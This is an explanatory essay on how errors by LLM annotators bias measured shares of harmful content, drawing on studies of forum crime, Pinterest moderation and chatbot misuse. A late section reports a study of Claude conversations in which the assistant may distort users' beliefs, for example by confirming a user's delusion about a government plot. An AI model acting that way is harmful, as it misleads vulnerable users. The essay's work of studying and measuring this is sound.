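So far the models have mostly flagged too much, but in other tests they flagged too little. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven existing safety test sets, with about 200 items from each, half harmful and half benign, so a perfect annotator would flag 50% of the items. The last column averages the share of benign items flagged and the share of harmful items caught.

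| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Share of all items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 25% | 40% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 28% |

GPT-4.1 mini is a smaller version of GPT-4.1, which labelled the Nulled data. If GPT-4.1 made the same kind of errors there, the reported crime share would be too low. These test sets are only weak evidence that it did, because they contain toxic statements and dangerous requests rather than account sales, and Hu's prompt was different.

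Models built for moderation also tend to miss harm. In *POLY-GUARD* (unrelated to the PolyGuard model), Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 of them on more than 100,000 examples based on real safety policies, and report that the models often erred towards false negatives rather than false positives. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) likewise reports that when classifiers made a mistake on harmful text, they mostly labelled it safe.

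In that study, models of every size and from four architectural families failed on one category, harm done through advice. Some labelled the harmful advice safe because it read like ordinary advice. Others put it in the category for the illegal act it was about. The paper attributes these errors to the category's definition, which is plausible because larger models should have done better if the problem were ability. A grey class defined as "may facilitate crime" could fail in the same way, since much of what helps a criminal reads like ordinary technical help.

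Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed any of these tendencies. When Hu ran models with three random seeds, their error rates barely changed (standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points), as expected, since the models always gave their most probable answer.

### What pushes the errors up or down

Alarming vocabulary is the best-demonstrated cause of over-flagging. The TikTok study tested both prompts on the same model and comments, so the fall in false positives must come from the change of prompt. Hakimi and colleagues think that the single question let GPT-5.2 label a comment hostile just because it mentioned immigration and sounded negative, and that answering in two steps prevented this. Their explanation fits the result, but the experiment shows only that the prompt mattered.

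Berlin and Swanda found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4 Nano, a very small model, on real ChatGPT conversations. In 93% of its disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6, only Nano flagged the conversation. It treated fictional characters as real victims and scam-baiting (deliberately wasting a scammer's time) as helping crime. A weak annotator could easily make similar mistakes on a forum where members call ordinary software "cracked" and a remote access trojan a "rat".

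The wording of a definition can matter even more. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label the 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions of each category, four of them published by other organizations. For non-violent crime, two sets of labels differed on 21% to 59% of conversations, depending on the definitions compared. For hate speech, which most definitions describe in similar terms, the range was 0.3% to 2%.

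None of these studies varied the wording of the grey class while keeping the rest of the codebook fixed. The effect of that wording on the size of the class is therefore conjecture, though a safe one when a rule covers a whole type of post, as with account sales in the Nulled prompt.

Some evidence suggests that models handle middle labels differently from outer ones. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three LLMs for the probability that a news sentence was factual, opinion or mixed. When a model chose "factual" or "opinion", a higher probability generally meant that more of the five human annotators had chosen the same label. There was no comparable trend for "mixed". A researcher who sends only low-confidence labels for human review could therefore miss many mistakes in the middle class.

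In the Nulled prompt, Hoheisel and colleagues tell the model to choose the less severe class when in doubt. This tie-breaking rule should lower the crime count, but they don't compare results with and without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. Berlin and Swanda similarly stated in each definition how conservative to be, for example "high" or "moderate", but two models given the same instruction still classified the same edge case differently. "When in doubt" has the same weakness because it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

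Missing context could push errors either way. The TikTok annotators, human and LLM, saw only the comments, so we can't tell from the study how the videos would have changed the labels. Without enough context, an annotator has to make assumptions about the writer. Berlin and Swanda attribute some of the remaining disagreement between models to how suspicious each one is of the user before it reads the conversation. Researchers could measure the effect of missing context on a forum by labelling the same posts with and without their links and replies.

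The popular idea that safety training makes models over-cautious is the weakest of these explanations. It could account for Llama's false alarms, but OLMo, the GPT models and most dedicated guard models in these tests tend to under-flag. Other training clearly matters. In Hu's test, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on another model's reasoning and allowed to reason before answering flagged 17% of benign items, down from 85%. But the comparison changed both the training and the way the model answered, and neither change isolates the effect of safety training.

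Models can also underuse the most severe label for reasons unrelated to safety. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI judge on ordered scales and finds that both placed items lower than human raters did. The possible causes it lists are overly literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training and a tendency to avoid top scores, but it concludes that the data can't distinguish between them. If "crime" is the top of a three-level scale, the same low scoring would move crime posts into the grey class.

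### How much of the error is ambiguity?

Some of a model's apparent errors result from questionable reference labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) manually checks its model's errors and attributes a substantial share to reference labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. Researchers need a second human opinion on the labels to estimate that share.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose estimating how hard a labelling task is from the mistakes people make on only a small sample. After the reference labels are final, two people who had no part in making them label the sample using the model's instructions. The method also separates errors of one level from errors of two or more, because confusing benign with crime suggests a deeper misunderstanding than confusing grey with crime.

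For each kind of error, let *h* be the new annotators' error rate and *m* the model's. The method attributes *hm*/(*h* + *m*) to the task and the rest of *m* to the model. If the new annotators make one-level errors on 10% of items and the model makes them on 30%, the task accounts for 7.5 of the model's 30 percentage points and the model for the other 22.5.

Xu and colleagues tested this on four educational tasks, such as rating how grammatical a sentence is. GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the share of error attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point on all four. They take this as evidence that better models reduce their own errors but not the ambiguity of the task.

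The formula makes that result likely whatever the cause. If a better model in the example above cut its error rate from 30% to 20%, the task's part would fall only from 7.5 to 6.7 points, even if every error it avoided was on an ambiguous item. The method compares how often people and models err, without checking whether they err on the same items.

For that reason, the text-by-text comparison by Nakamura and colleagues is better evidence of shared ambiguity. But it can't show that every disagreement on an ambiguous text is legitimate, because a model may also misread a text that people find debatable. To find out, someone has to reread the disputed items and decide whether the codebook allows both labels. Berlin and Swanda did this for a sample of the 191 disagreements left between their three strongest models, and judged most of the sample ambiguous. The models typically cited real but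 different rules. In more than 20 cases, for example, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for educational content.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

When several models give the same label, they may all be making the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often this happens when LLMs judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were correct about 92% of the time on one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean that the models erred independently.

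By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* give as much information about an average error rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The three judges here had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Ten judges made from five smaller open models, each run with two styles of prompt, had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5.

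On a second test set, about safety, the three leading models had an error correlation of 0.60. Individually, they were right 71% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 68% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Wrong reference labels may explain part of the correlation. Suppose that 4% of the reference labels are wrong and that each model makes independent mistakes on another 4% of items. Each model would score about 92%, like the three above, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, because all of them would usually be marked wrong on the same mislabelled items. Hossain and colleagues don't identify the cause of the correlation among leading models. Agreement alone can't identify it either, because models agree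 both when they share a mistake and when they are right and the reference is wrong.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review. This finds ambiguous texts efficiently, but it would miss many of the TikTok comments on border control, where all four set-ups tended to make the same mistake. Reviewers also need a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

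When one model labels a whole corpus, it is more likely to repeat the same mistake across similar texts. Suppose 40% of careful coders would label each of 10,000 nearly identical advertisements crime, and 60% would label it grey. A hundred coders labelling a hundred each would label about 4,000 of them crime. A single model would probably treat most of them alike, so it could label almost none or almost all of them crime. Adding more advertisements of the same kind wouldn't bring the proportion closer to 40%, since the model would make the same choice again.

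Real posts vary more than these, and some errors will cancel out. But the errors cancel fully only if the model wrongly adds as many posts to a class as it wrongly removes, and using a larger corpus doesn't make those two numbers equal.

### Few confusion matrices have three levels

A confusion matrix would show which way a particular model errs with a particular codebook, but there is little published evidence for current LLMs and three-level harm labels. Wang and Li come closest, with matrices for GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on 2,974 online comments. Human annotators labelled 2,033 of the comments "no hate", 187 "unclear" and 754 "hate".

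The middle row of such a matrix contains only 187 comments, so the 95% margin of error for a proportion in that row can be as large as 7 points either way. "Unclear" is also a poor substitute for "grey", and the Nulled codebook separates the two.

*DariMis* (2026) has a more suitable middle category, but its annotator was a small language model trained for the task, not a current LLM. The model sorted YouTube videos in Dari, a language of Afghanistan, into true, partly true and misinformation. Of all its errors, 29.1% were misinformation labelled as partly true, and 23.9% were partly true videos labelled as misinformation. Only 4.3% were confusions between true and misinformation.

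The paper reports that 56.8% of errors involved the middle class. But with three classes, any error that doesn't involve the middle one must confuse the two extremes, and only about 4% of errors did that, so the figure should be about 96%. It is more useful to compare the directions of the errors. The model wrongly moved slightly more videos out of the misinformation class than into it, which made misinformation look a little rarer than it was.

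## How do errors in the grey class change the reported share of crime?

Suppose that an LLM annotator labels 10,000 forum posts, of which 3,500 are truly benign, 3,500 grey and 3,000 crime-related. "Truly grey" here means that the codebook places the post in the grey class. The annotator makes mistakes at the rates in this confusion matrix:

| True class | True share | Labelled benign | Labelled grey | Labelled crime |
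|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 35% | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Grey | 35% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Crime | 30% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The annotator labels 2,700 of the 3,000 crime posts (90%) and 525 of the 3,500 grey posts (15%) as crime. This adds up to 3,225 of the forum's 10,000 posts, so the reported share of crime is 32.25%, compared with a true share of 30%.

Every measured share is a sum of this kind. For each true class, multiply its true share by the probability that one of its posts receives the label in question, then add up the results. Let *b*, *g* and *c* be the true shares of benign, grey and crime posts, let *B*, *G* and *C* be the measured shares, and let P(crime | grey) be the probability that a grey post receives the crime label. Then:

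- *B* = *b* × P(benign | benign) + *g* × P(benign | grey) + *c* × P(benign | crime)
- *G* = *b* × P(grey | benign) + *g* × P(grey | grey) + *c* × P(grey | crime)
- *C* = *b* × P(crime | benign) + *g* × P(crime | grey) + *c* × P(crime | crime)

In matrix form, this is (*B*, *G*, *C*) = (*b*, *g*, *c*) × *M*, where *M* is the confusion matrix with one row per true class. For the forum above, (0.35, 0.35, 0.30) × *M* = (0.385, 0.2925, 0.3225). *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) treats the same relation as a system of linear equations whose coefficients are the misclassification probabilities. Statisticians use the term misclassification bias for the difference between the expected measured share and the true share, and *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021) applies it to shares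 estimated by machine learning.

Dobi and colleagues point out that the equation also works for views or comments, as long as the error rates are weighted the same way.

### Same accuracy, different crime shares

The annotator above split its mislabelled grey posts evenly between benign and crime. The next table varies only that split. The annotator still labels 70% of grey posts correctly, and its error rates on benign and crime posts stay the same.

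| Where the other 30% of grey posts go | Measured benign | Measured grey | Measured crime | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points to benign, 15 to crime | 38.5% | 29.25% | 32.25% | 84.75% |
| 5 points to benign, 25 to crime | 35% | 29.25% | 35.75% | 84.75% |
| 25 points to benign, 5 to crime | 42% | 29.25% | 28.75% | 84.75% |
| *True shares* | *35%* | *35%* | *30%* | |

Accuracy is the same in each case because it depends only on the number of correct labels (3,325 benign, 2,450 grey and 2,700 crime). The measured grey share is also the same, because the grey class always loses 1,050 posts and gains 475 (175 benign and 300 crime). Anyone comparing these annotators by accuracy or measured grey share would find no difference between one that overstates the crime share by 5.75 percentage points and one that understates it by 1.25.

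The even split also overstates crime, by 2.25 points. The crime class gains 525 posts, which is 15% of the large grey class, and loses only 300. Fang and colleagues describe random error as variation that doesn't consistently push labels in one direction, but an annotator with no leaning either way on grey posts can still inflate the crime share because there are many grey posts to get wrong.

Real models with nearly equal scores can also err in different directions. Dobi and colleagues compared several LLMs with a single human reviewer on content that experts had already labelled. In one policy area, GPT-5 with a basic prompt scored 8.5 points below the reviewer on F1, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.8 points below. However, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 4.5 more of every 100 non-violating items than the reviewer did, while Claude wrongly flagged 2.7 fewer. GPT-5 also caught 5.6 more of every 100 violating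 items than Claude. Both differences raise GPT-5's measured rate of violations. If those error rates held elsewhere, that rate would be 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher than Claude's on the same content, whatever the true prevalence. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a model as implicitly choosing an error profile.

### When the errors cancel

The measured crime share is correct when the number of posts wrongly labelled crime equals the number of crime posts given another label. In the example, the annotator labels 300 crime posts grey and no benign posts crime, so the errors cancel if it also labels 300 of the 3,500 grey posts (about 8.6%) crime. Measured crime is then 30%, the true share, even though the annotator has confused grey and crime on 600 posts.

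The other classes don't have to balance at the same time. In this case the remaining 750 mislabelled grey posts go to benign, and measured benign is 40.75% instead of 35%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which deals with errors in predicted race, gives the condition for all classes to balance, which is that each must gain as many items as it loses. The example can't meet this condition while the annotator mislabels 30% of grey posts, because the grey class loses more than twice as many posts as it gains. In the earlier case where 25 points went to crime, the benign class lost 175 posts and gained 175, so a researcher who checked only the benign share would have found no error.

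Opposite errors also cancel in real data. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small open models label 500 tweets as hate speech or not. According to the reference labels, 43.0% were hate speech, and Zephyr also labelled 43.0% as hate speech. Its error rates imply that it missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285. Mistral and Qwen, given the same prompt, labelled 75.2% and 70.6% as hate speech.

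Zephyr's estimate no longer matched when the prompt changed. It was 36.6% when the prompt described Zephyr as a deterministic classification function, and 47.0% when the prompt allowed it to reason first. Its errors also didn't balance on the related task of detecting offensive language. Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of the others, so it heavily undercounted offensive tweets.

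### When the mix of content changes

Even with the same model, prompt and error rates, errors that cancel on one set of posts usually won't cancel on another. With two classes, the errors cancel at only one prevalence, which equals *f* / (*f* + 1 − *r*), where *f* is the false positive rate and *r* is recall. That prevalence is 43% for Zephyr on hate speech and 92% for Mistral, which wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless tweets and missed 5.1% of hateful ones. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) compares such a classifier to a broken clock, which is also occasionally right.

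Below that prevalence the measured rate is too high, and above it too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this for LLMs that mark answers as correct or incorrect. It follows that errors flatten changes. Each extra point of true prevalence adds only *r* − *f* points to the measured rate. If hate speech rose from 30% to 60% of tweets, Zephyr would report a rise from about 37% to 51%. (The next section covers the case where prevalence is close to zero.)

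With three classes, the effect of labelling errors on the reported share of crime depends on the ratio of grey to crime posts. In the balanced version of the example, the annotator labels 8.6% of grey posts as crime and 10% of crime posts as grey, so the errors cancel when there are seven grey posts for every six crime posts.

| True benign | True grey | True crime | Measured crime |
|---|---|---|---|
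| 35% | 35% | 30% | 30.0% |
| 67.5% | 17.5% | 15% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 31.3% |
| 35% | 50% | 15% | 17.8% |
| 35% | 20% | 45% | 42.2% |

The third row has the same amount of crime as the first, but grey posts have replaced benign ones, and the model labels some grey posts as crime. A researcher who had merged benign and grey into "not crime" would see the false positive rate rise from 4.3% to 6.1% and might suspect that the model had changed.

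Error rates measured on a test set may not apply to new data. Lee and colleagues assume that an LLM's behaviour depends only on the true label, whatever the mix of labels. That can be reasonable when benign, grey and crime are separate classes but fail when benign and grey are merged into "not crime", because the merged class contains easy benign posts and harder grey ones in proportions that vary between datasets.

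The grey class may contain such a mixture too. Suppose an annotator labels 40% of account advertisements as crime but only 5% of discussions about game cheats. It would give the crime label to 22.5% of grey posts if the class were split evenly between the two, and to 33% if advertisements grew to four-fifths of the class. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, shifts in topic and the handling of ambiguous cases cause more of the day-to-day movement in Pinterest's figures than sampling error does.

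On Nulled, a change in the mix of posts could account for the whole rise in measured crime, from 24.8% of opening posts in 2015 to 28.1% in early 2016. Suppose the true crime share was 16.4% in both periods, while the true grey share grew from 50.1% to 66.8%. An annotator that labelled 90% of crime posts and 20% of grey posts as crime would then report 24.8% and 28.1%. If it also labelled 5% of benign posts, 10% of crime posts and 70% of grey posts as grey, as in the example, it would reproduce the published grey shares too. If it labelled the unclear posts correctly, its overall accuracy would be about 81%, close to the 83% that Hoheisel and colleagues found. Nobody outside the study knows whether GPT-4.1 labelled a fifth of the grey posts as crime, but the published figures don't rule it out.

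### Strict and loose counts depend on different errors

Confusing benign with grey affects only the strict count, which treats grey as harmful, and confusing grey with crime affects only the loose count, which treats grey as harmless. Confusing benign with crime affects both counts.

| Where the mislabelled grey posts go | Loose count (true value 30%) | Strict count (true value 65%) |
|---|---|---|
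| Evenly to benign and crime | 32.25% | 61.5% |
| Mostly to crime | 35.75% | 65% |
| Mostly to benign | 28.75% | 58% |

The annotator with the least accurate loose count has a perfect strict count. The annotator whose mistakes are mostly benign labels has the most accurate loose count, but its strict count is off by seven points. A team should therefore spend most of its checking time on posts near the line between grey and crime if it plans to report the loose count, and on posts near the line between benign and grey if it plans to report the strict count.

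One example that Hoheisel and colleagues published is near the line between grey and crime. In it, a user shares a "verified, cracked" account. The post is labelled crime, although the prompt lists sharing accounts under grey. The word "cracked" may be the reason, since the prompt lists cracked software under crime. If the label is wrong, it adds one post to the loose count and doesn't change the strict count.

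So far the measured grey class has been too small, but it can also be too large. Benign and crime are the two ends of the scale, so errors on either can only move posts inward, and an annotator that avoids the extremes will label some of both as grey. One such annotator might label every grey post correctly but put 25% of benign posts and 30% of crime posts in the grey class. It would be right 82.25% of the time, almost as often as the annotators above. On the same forum it would report a loose count of 21%, which is far too low, and a strict count of 73.75%, which is too high. A reader would probably attribute the wide gap between the two counts to ambiguous posts, though the annotator's errors cause much of it.

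Some models do pull their ratings towards the middle of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) tested three LLMs on 597 drawings with clinical scores from 0 to 5. Their errors clustered near the ends of the scale, with 0 rated as 1 and 5 rated as 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the top score to only 3 of the 100 drawings with a clinical score of 5. GPT-5 gave it to 22 of them, and to 52 after being shown some examples, but its ratings still leaned towards the middle. Image classifiers trained for the task did not show this pattern.

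Kotte found a similar effect in text. In 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% opposed it according to the reference labels, but with the plain prompt the three models labelled only 27.9% to 43.9% as opposed. They labelled many of the opposed tweets they missed as "none", the neutral class. These were small models and a single topic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 prompt for Nulled also creates a different bias, because its rule to choose the milder label when in doubt lowers both counts.

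### From 9% to 43% on Nulled

We can work out how wrong the 25.57% could be even without a confusion matrix for GPT-4.1. The true crime share equals the measured share, minus the posts wrongly labelled crime, plus the crime posts that got another label. We assume that 17% of all labels are wrong, as in the test on 100 posts.

If all of these errors are grey or benign posts labelled crime, the true crime share is 25.57% − 17%, or about 9%. If they are all crime posts with a milder label, it is 25.57% + 17%, or about 43%. Every value in between is also possible. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, gives this range as a general result: the measured share plus or minus the largest possible share of errors, cut off at 0% and 100%. Horowitz and Manski had derived it in 1995 from a different model of error. Without some limit on the errors, the measured share is compatible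 with any true share.

The 17% error rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11% to 26%. If the rate were 11%, the crime share would lie between about 15% and 37%. If it were 26%, the share could lie anywhere from zero to 52%.

The true range is probably much narrower than 9% to 43%, because the extremes require very one-sided errors. At the lower end, two-thirds of the posts labelled crime would actually be benign or grey, and GPT-4.1 would never have missed a crime post. At the upper end, it would have missed 40% of the crime posts without wrongly labelling any other post as crime. In both cases, it would also never have confused benign with grey, which is hard to believe when the posts include both game tips and game cheats.

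Errors between benign and grey count toward the 17% but don't affect the crime share. If they made up half of the errors, and the rest were between grey and crime, the range would shrink to 17%–34%. If no more than three-quarters of those remaining errors also went in the same direction, the range would be about 21%–30%. These proportions are guesses, but the worked example also supports a narrower range. Its annotators were wrong 15.25% of the time, but their crime shares were off by at most 5.75 points.

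*Skip sequencing* gives a second formula, which also narrows the range by assuming that the annotator labels at least a certain proportion of each class correctly. If GPT-4.1 gave the crime label to at least 83% of crime posts and to no more than 17% of the others, the true share would be between 10% and 31%. The upper limit falls from 43% because GPT-4.1 could no longer have missed 40% of the crime posts. The lower limit hardly changes because 17% of the other posts is still a very large number. It is unknown whether GPT-4.1 met this standard.

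Hoheisel and colleagues also report a precision of 84.4%, but don't explain how they averaged it over the classes. If it is a simple average over benign, grey and crime, the precision for crime must be at least 53%, because the other two can't exceed 100%. At most 47% of the crime labels would then be wrong, and the true share of crime would be at least 14%. If the average also includes "unclear", the minimum precision is 38%, which barely improves on the original lower limit.

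It would help far more to know how many of the 100 test posts the researchers labelled as crime and how many GPT-4.1 did, but neither number has been published. Errors in opposite directions cancel in both the test set and the forum, so the difference between these totals estimates the net error in the crime share. If GPT-4.1 had labelled 29 posts as crime and the researchers 26, the published share would probably be about three points too high. With 17 errors in 100 posts, the 95% margin on that estimate would be at most about 8 points either way. Reducing it to 2 points could take about 1,600 test posts.

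This shortcut works only if the test posts have roughly the same mix of classes as the forum. Hoheisel and colleagues don't report the mix or how they chose the posts. If they included similar numbers of benign, grey and crime posts, which would be a sensible way to test a prompt, even the 83% might not apply to the forum. The annotator in the first table would be 85% accurate on equal numbers of each class, but only 79% on a forum where 60% of posts were grey and the rest were split evenly between benign and crime. In that case readers would need the whole confusion matrix, with the number of test posts in each row.

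## What happens to the estimate when misuse is rare, as in chatbot traffic?

GPT-4.1 put about a quarter of Nulled's opening posts in the crime class. Chatbot misuse is usually much rarer, often well below 1% of conversations. At that rate, the harmless conversations an annotator flags by mistake can easily outnumber the harmful ones it catches.

With only two classes, harmful and harmless, the equation from the previous section shrinks to one line:

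measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Dobi and colleagues consider a policy area in which 0.1% of views are of violating content and the false positive rate is also 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are of violating content, and if recall is 90%, the annotator flags 900 of these. It also flags 999 of the other 999,000. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the prevalence, and slightly more than half of the flags are wrong.

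The table keeps the same annotator and varies the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Measured rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0% | 0.10% | 100% |

If violations fell from 0.1% to 0.01% of views, the measured rate would fall by less than half. Even with no violations, the measured rate would still be 0.10%.

When misuse is rare, recall affects the estimate much less than the false positive rate does. In the first example, lowering recall from 90% to 50% would remove 400 of the 1,899 flags, while raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would add almost 4,000. For this reason, Pinterest's staff write their prompts to keep the false positive rate as low as possible while holding recall above a minimum.

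Confirming a false positive rate this small requires checking many harmless items. If reviewers check 3,000 and find no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, because the upper end of the 95% interval is about three divided by the number of items checked. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their checks around the number of harmless items they need.

### How Pinterest measures rare violations

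Every day, Pinterest uses an LLM to label a new sample of viewed content, typically 10,000 to 100,000 items per policy area. The sampling favours items that existing safety software rates as risky, so violations are 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they would be if items were chosen by views alone.

This saves money, but it gives some mistakes a lot of weight. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. The estimate then divides the item's views by that chance, so the views cancel and the item's weight is inversely proportional to its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, one false positive with a score of 0.02 counts as much as 40 correct flags with scores of 0.8 each. Dobi and colleagues' system marks days on which a few such items dominate the result.

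Before a metric is launched, the LLM's rate has to come close to the rate from a majority vote of three human reviewers. After launch, reviewers regularly label a random part of the daily sample. They use the daily sample because a more convenient set of test items could be easier or harder to label than the content that gets most of the views.

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts for known error rates, once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The annotator in the first example would be far over that threshold, since its false positive rate is more than half its measured rate.

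Staff also treat a sudden increase as suspect until they have ruled out labelling errors. They run the LLM again on the same items and send the flags that most affect the estimate to experts. Expert review is more useful, because an LLM tends to repeat its mistakes. Suspicion of increases is reasonable when false positives are the main problem, but a team that checked only increases would correct errors on high days and not on low ones, so its average would drift downwards.

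Outsiders can't judge how accurate the published series are, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures and most of its error rates confidential.

Pinterest's experts usually find that false positives are borderline rather than benign. Dobi and colleagues argue that a series of estimates inflated by these errors therefore still tracks how bad the site is for its users. That is a reasonable defence for a company monitoring its own site, but it is less help to someone who wants to know how many people misuse a chatbot, because the inflation depends on how much borderline content there is.

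### Twenty grey conversations for every criminal one

In a hypothetical set of a million chatbot conversations, 1,000 (0.1%) are criminal, 20,000 (2%) are grey and the rest are benign. The annotator correctly labels 90% of the criminal conversations. It also mislabels 10% of the grey ones as criminal, but none of the benign ones. The second column of figures shows what happens if the number of grey conversations doubles, and the third shows what happens if the number of criminal conversations doubles.

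| | Starting point | Grey doubles to 4% | Crime doubles to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conversations flagged | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Grey conversations flagged | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Measured rate | 0.29% | 0.49% | 0.38% |
| Precision | 31% | 18% | 47% |
| False positive rate | 0.20% | 0.40% | 0.20% |

At the starting point, the measured rate is nearly three times the true rate, even though the annotator correctly classifies 99.8% of conversations as criminal or not.

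The measured rate rises by 69% when grey content doubles with no change in crime, but by only 31% when crime itself doubles. Grey content might double because a new coding feature brought in thousands of programmers with questions about software vulnerabilities. A company that saw the resulting rise would probably announce a surge in misuse and look for its cause among criminals.

The annotator treats a grey conversation in exactly the same way in all three cases, yet its false positive rate doubles in one of them, because the two-class formula merges grey with benign. Written out, the false positive rate is:

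false positive rate = share of non-criminal items that are grey × P(crime | grey) + share that are benign × P(crime | benign)

At the starting point this gives 20,000/999,000 × 10%, or 0.20%. The rate therefore depends on both the annotator and the population, so reporting it for the annotator alone is incomplete.

Errors on benign conversations can also matter, because there are so many of these conversations. If the annotator labelled one in a thousand as criminal, that would add 979 flags and raise the measured rate to 0.39%. Grey conversations would still be the larger source of errors, in line with what Pinterest's experts found.

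### Testing on the wrong mix

Suppose a team tests this annotator on equal numbers of benign, grey and criminal conversations. Half of the non-criminal conversations are grey, so the false positive rate is 5%. At that rate, the annotator would produce about 50,000 false flags in the million conversations, 17 times the total number of flags it actually produces.

Another team tests the annotator only on obvious crimes and obviously benign requests, perhaps because it dropped every item that its reviewers disagreed about. It finds a false positive rate of zero and concludes that all 2,900 flags are correct, although 2,000 of them are wrong. Both teams tested the annotator carefully, but neither result is close to 0.20%.

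Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that the mix of labels in a test sample can greatly affect how often people agree with a model. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot completed their tasks, and two people checked a sample that overrepresented the less common labels. One person agreed with the model on 52% of the sample and the other on 39%. After weighting the sample by each label's real frequency, they estimated that the two would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of all conversations. They still advise caution about these labels, because the two people often disagreed with each other.

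The same study suggests that a rate from one chatbot shouldn't be applied to another. It compares Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations widely used in research. WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users and were very unlike typical ones. The mix of tasks also changed over time. Between the first and last ten days studied, requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks on Copilot and from 22.8% to 55.3% in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure grey requests, but their share could change as much.

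On Copilot, individual users hardly changed their habits, so the change came mainly from new users. A company's measured rate of misuse could therefore rise or fall even if its existing users behave as before.

Even chatbots on the same website can have different users. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. They looked at the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before seeing any reply. A moderation tool flagged 0.20% to 7.03% of these for harassment or hate, depending on the model. After they removed duplicates, the highest rate was still about 15 times the lowest.

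### Severe cases among 1.5 million Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025 for those in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They call this "disempowerment potential". A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the potential in the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe.

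Severe distortion of beliefs about reality was the most common of the three severe kinds. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140.

Moderate and severe cases can be hard to tell apart. According to the codebook, a case is moderate if Claude tells a user that a neighbour could well be spying through the television, and severe if Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

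To test Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for disempowerment potential and four for related factors such as emotional attachment. Opus matched 74.3% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96.3%, so it was off by exactly one level on 77. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of those 77 confused moderate with severe, so we can't tell from this test how reliably Opus separates the two.

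They chose Opus over Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its labels came within one level more often, although Sonnet had slightly more exact matches. Coming within one level is a poor criterion for counting severe cases, because a moderate conversation labelled severe meets it.

Fifty conversations are also too few to measure a small false positive rate. Wrongly rating 1% of the screened conversations as severe would give Opus about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole reported total. Even if a test on 50 conversations found no such mistake, the error rate could still be 6%.

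The test conversations also came from a different population. They were English conversations on which users had given feedback, and the researchers deliberately oversampled those that looked severe. The screening model kept 21.6% of a sample of feedback conversations and 7.4% of the random ones, so the two populations contain different amounts of relevant material.

The claim that severe cases occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations is safer than the figure of 0.076%, because any false positives would mean the true rate is even lower. Missed cases could still make the claim wrong: if every flag were correct but the system caught less than 76% of severe cases, the true rate would be above 0.1%. Screening alone removed about 12% of the feedback conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales.

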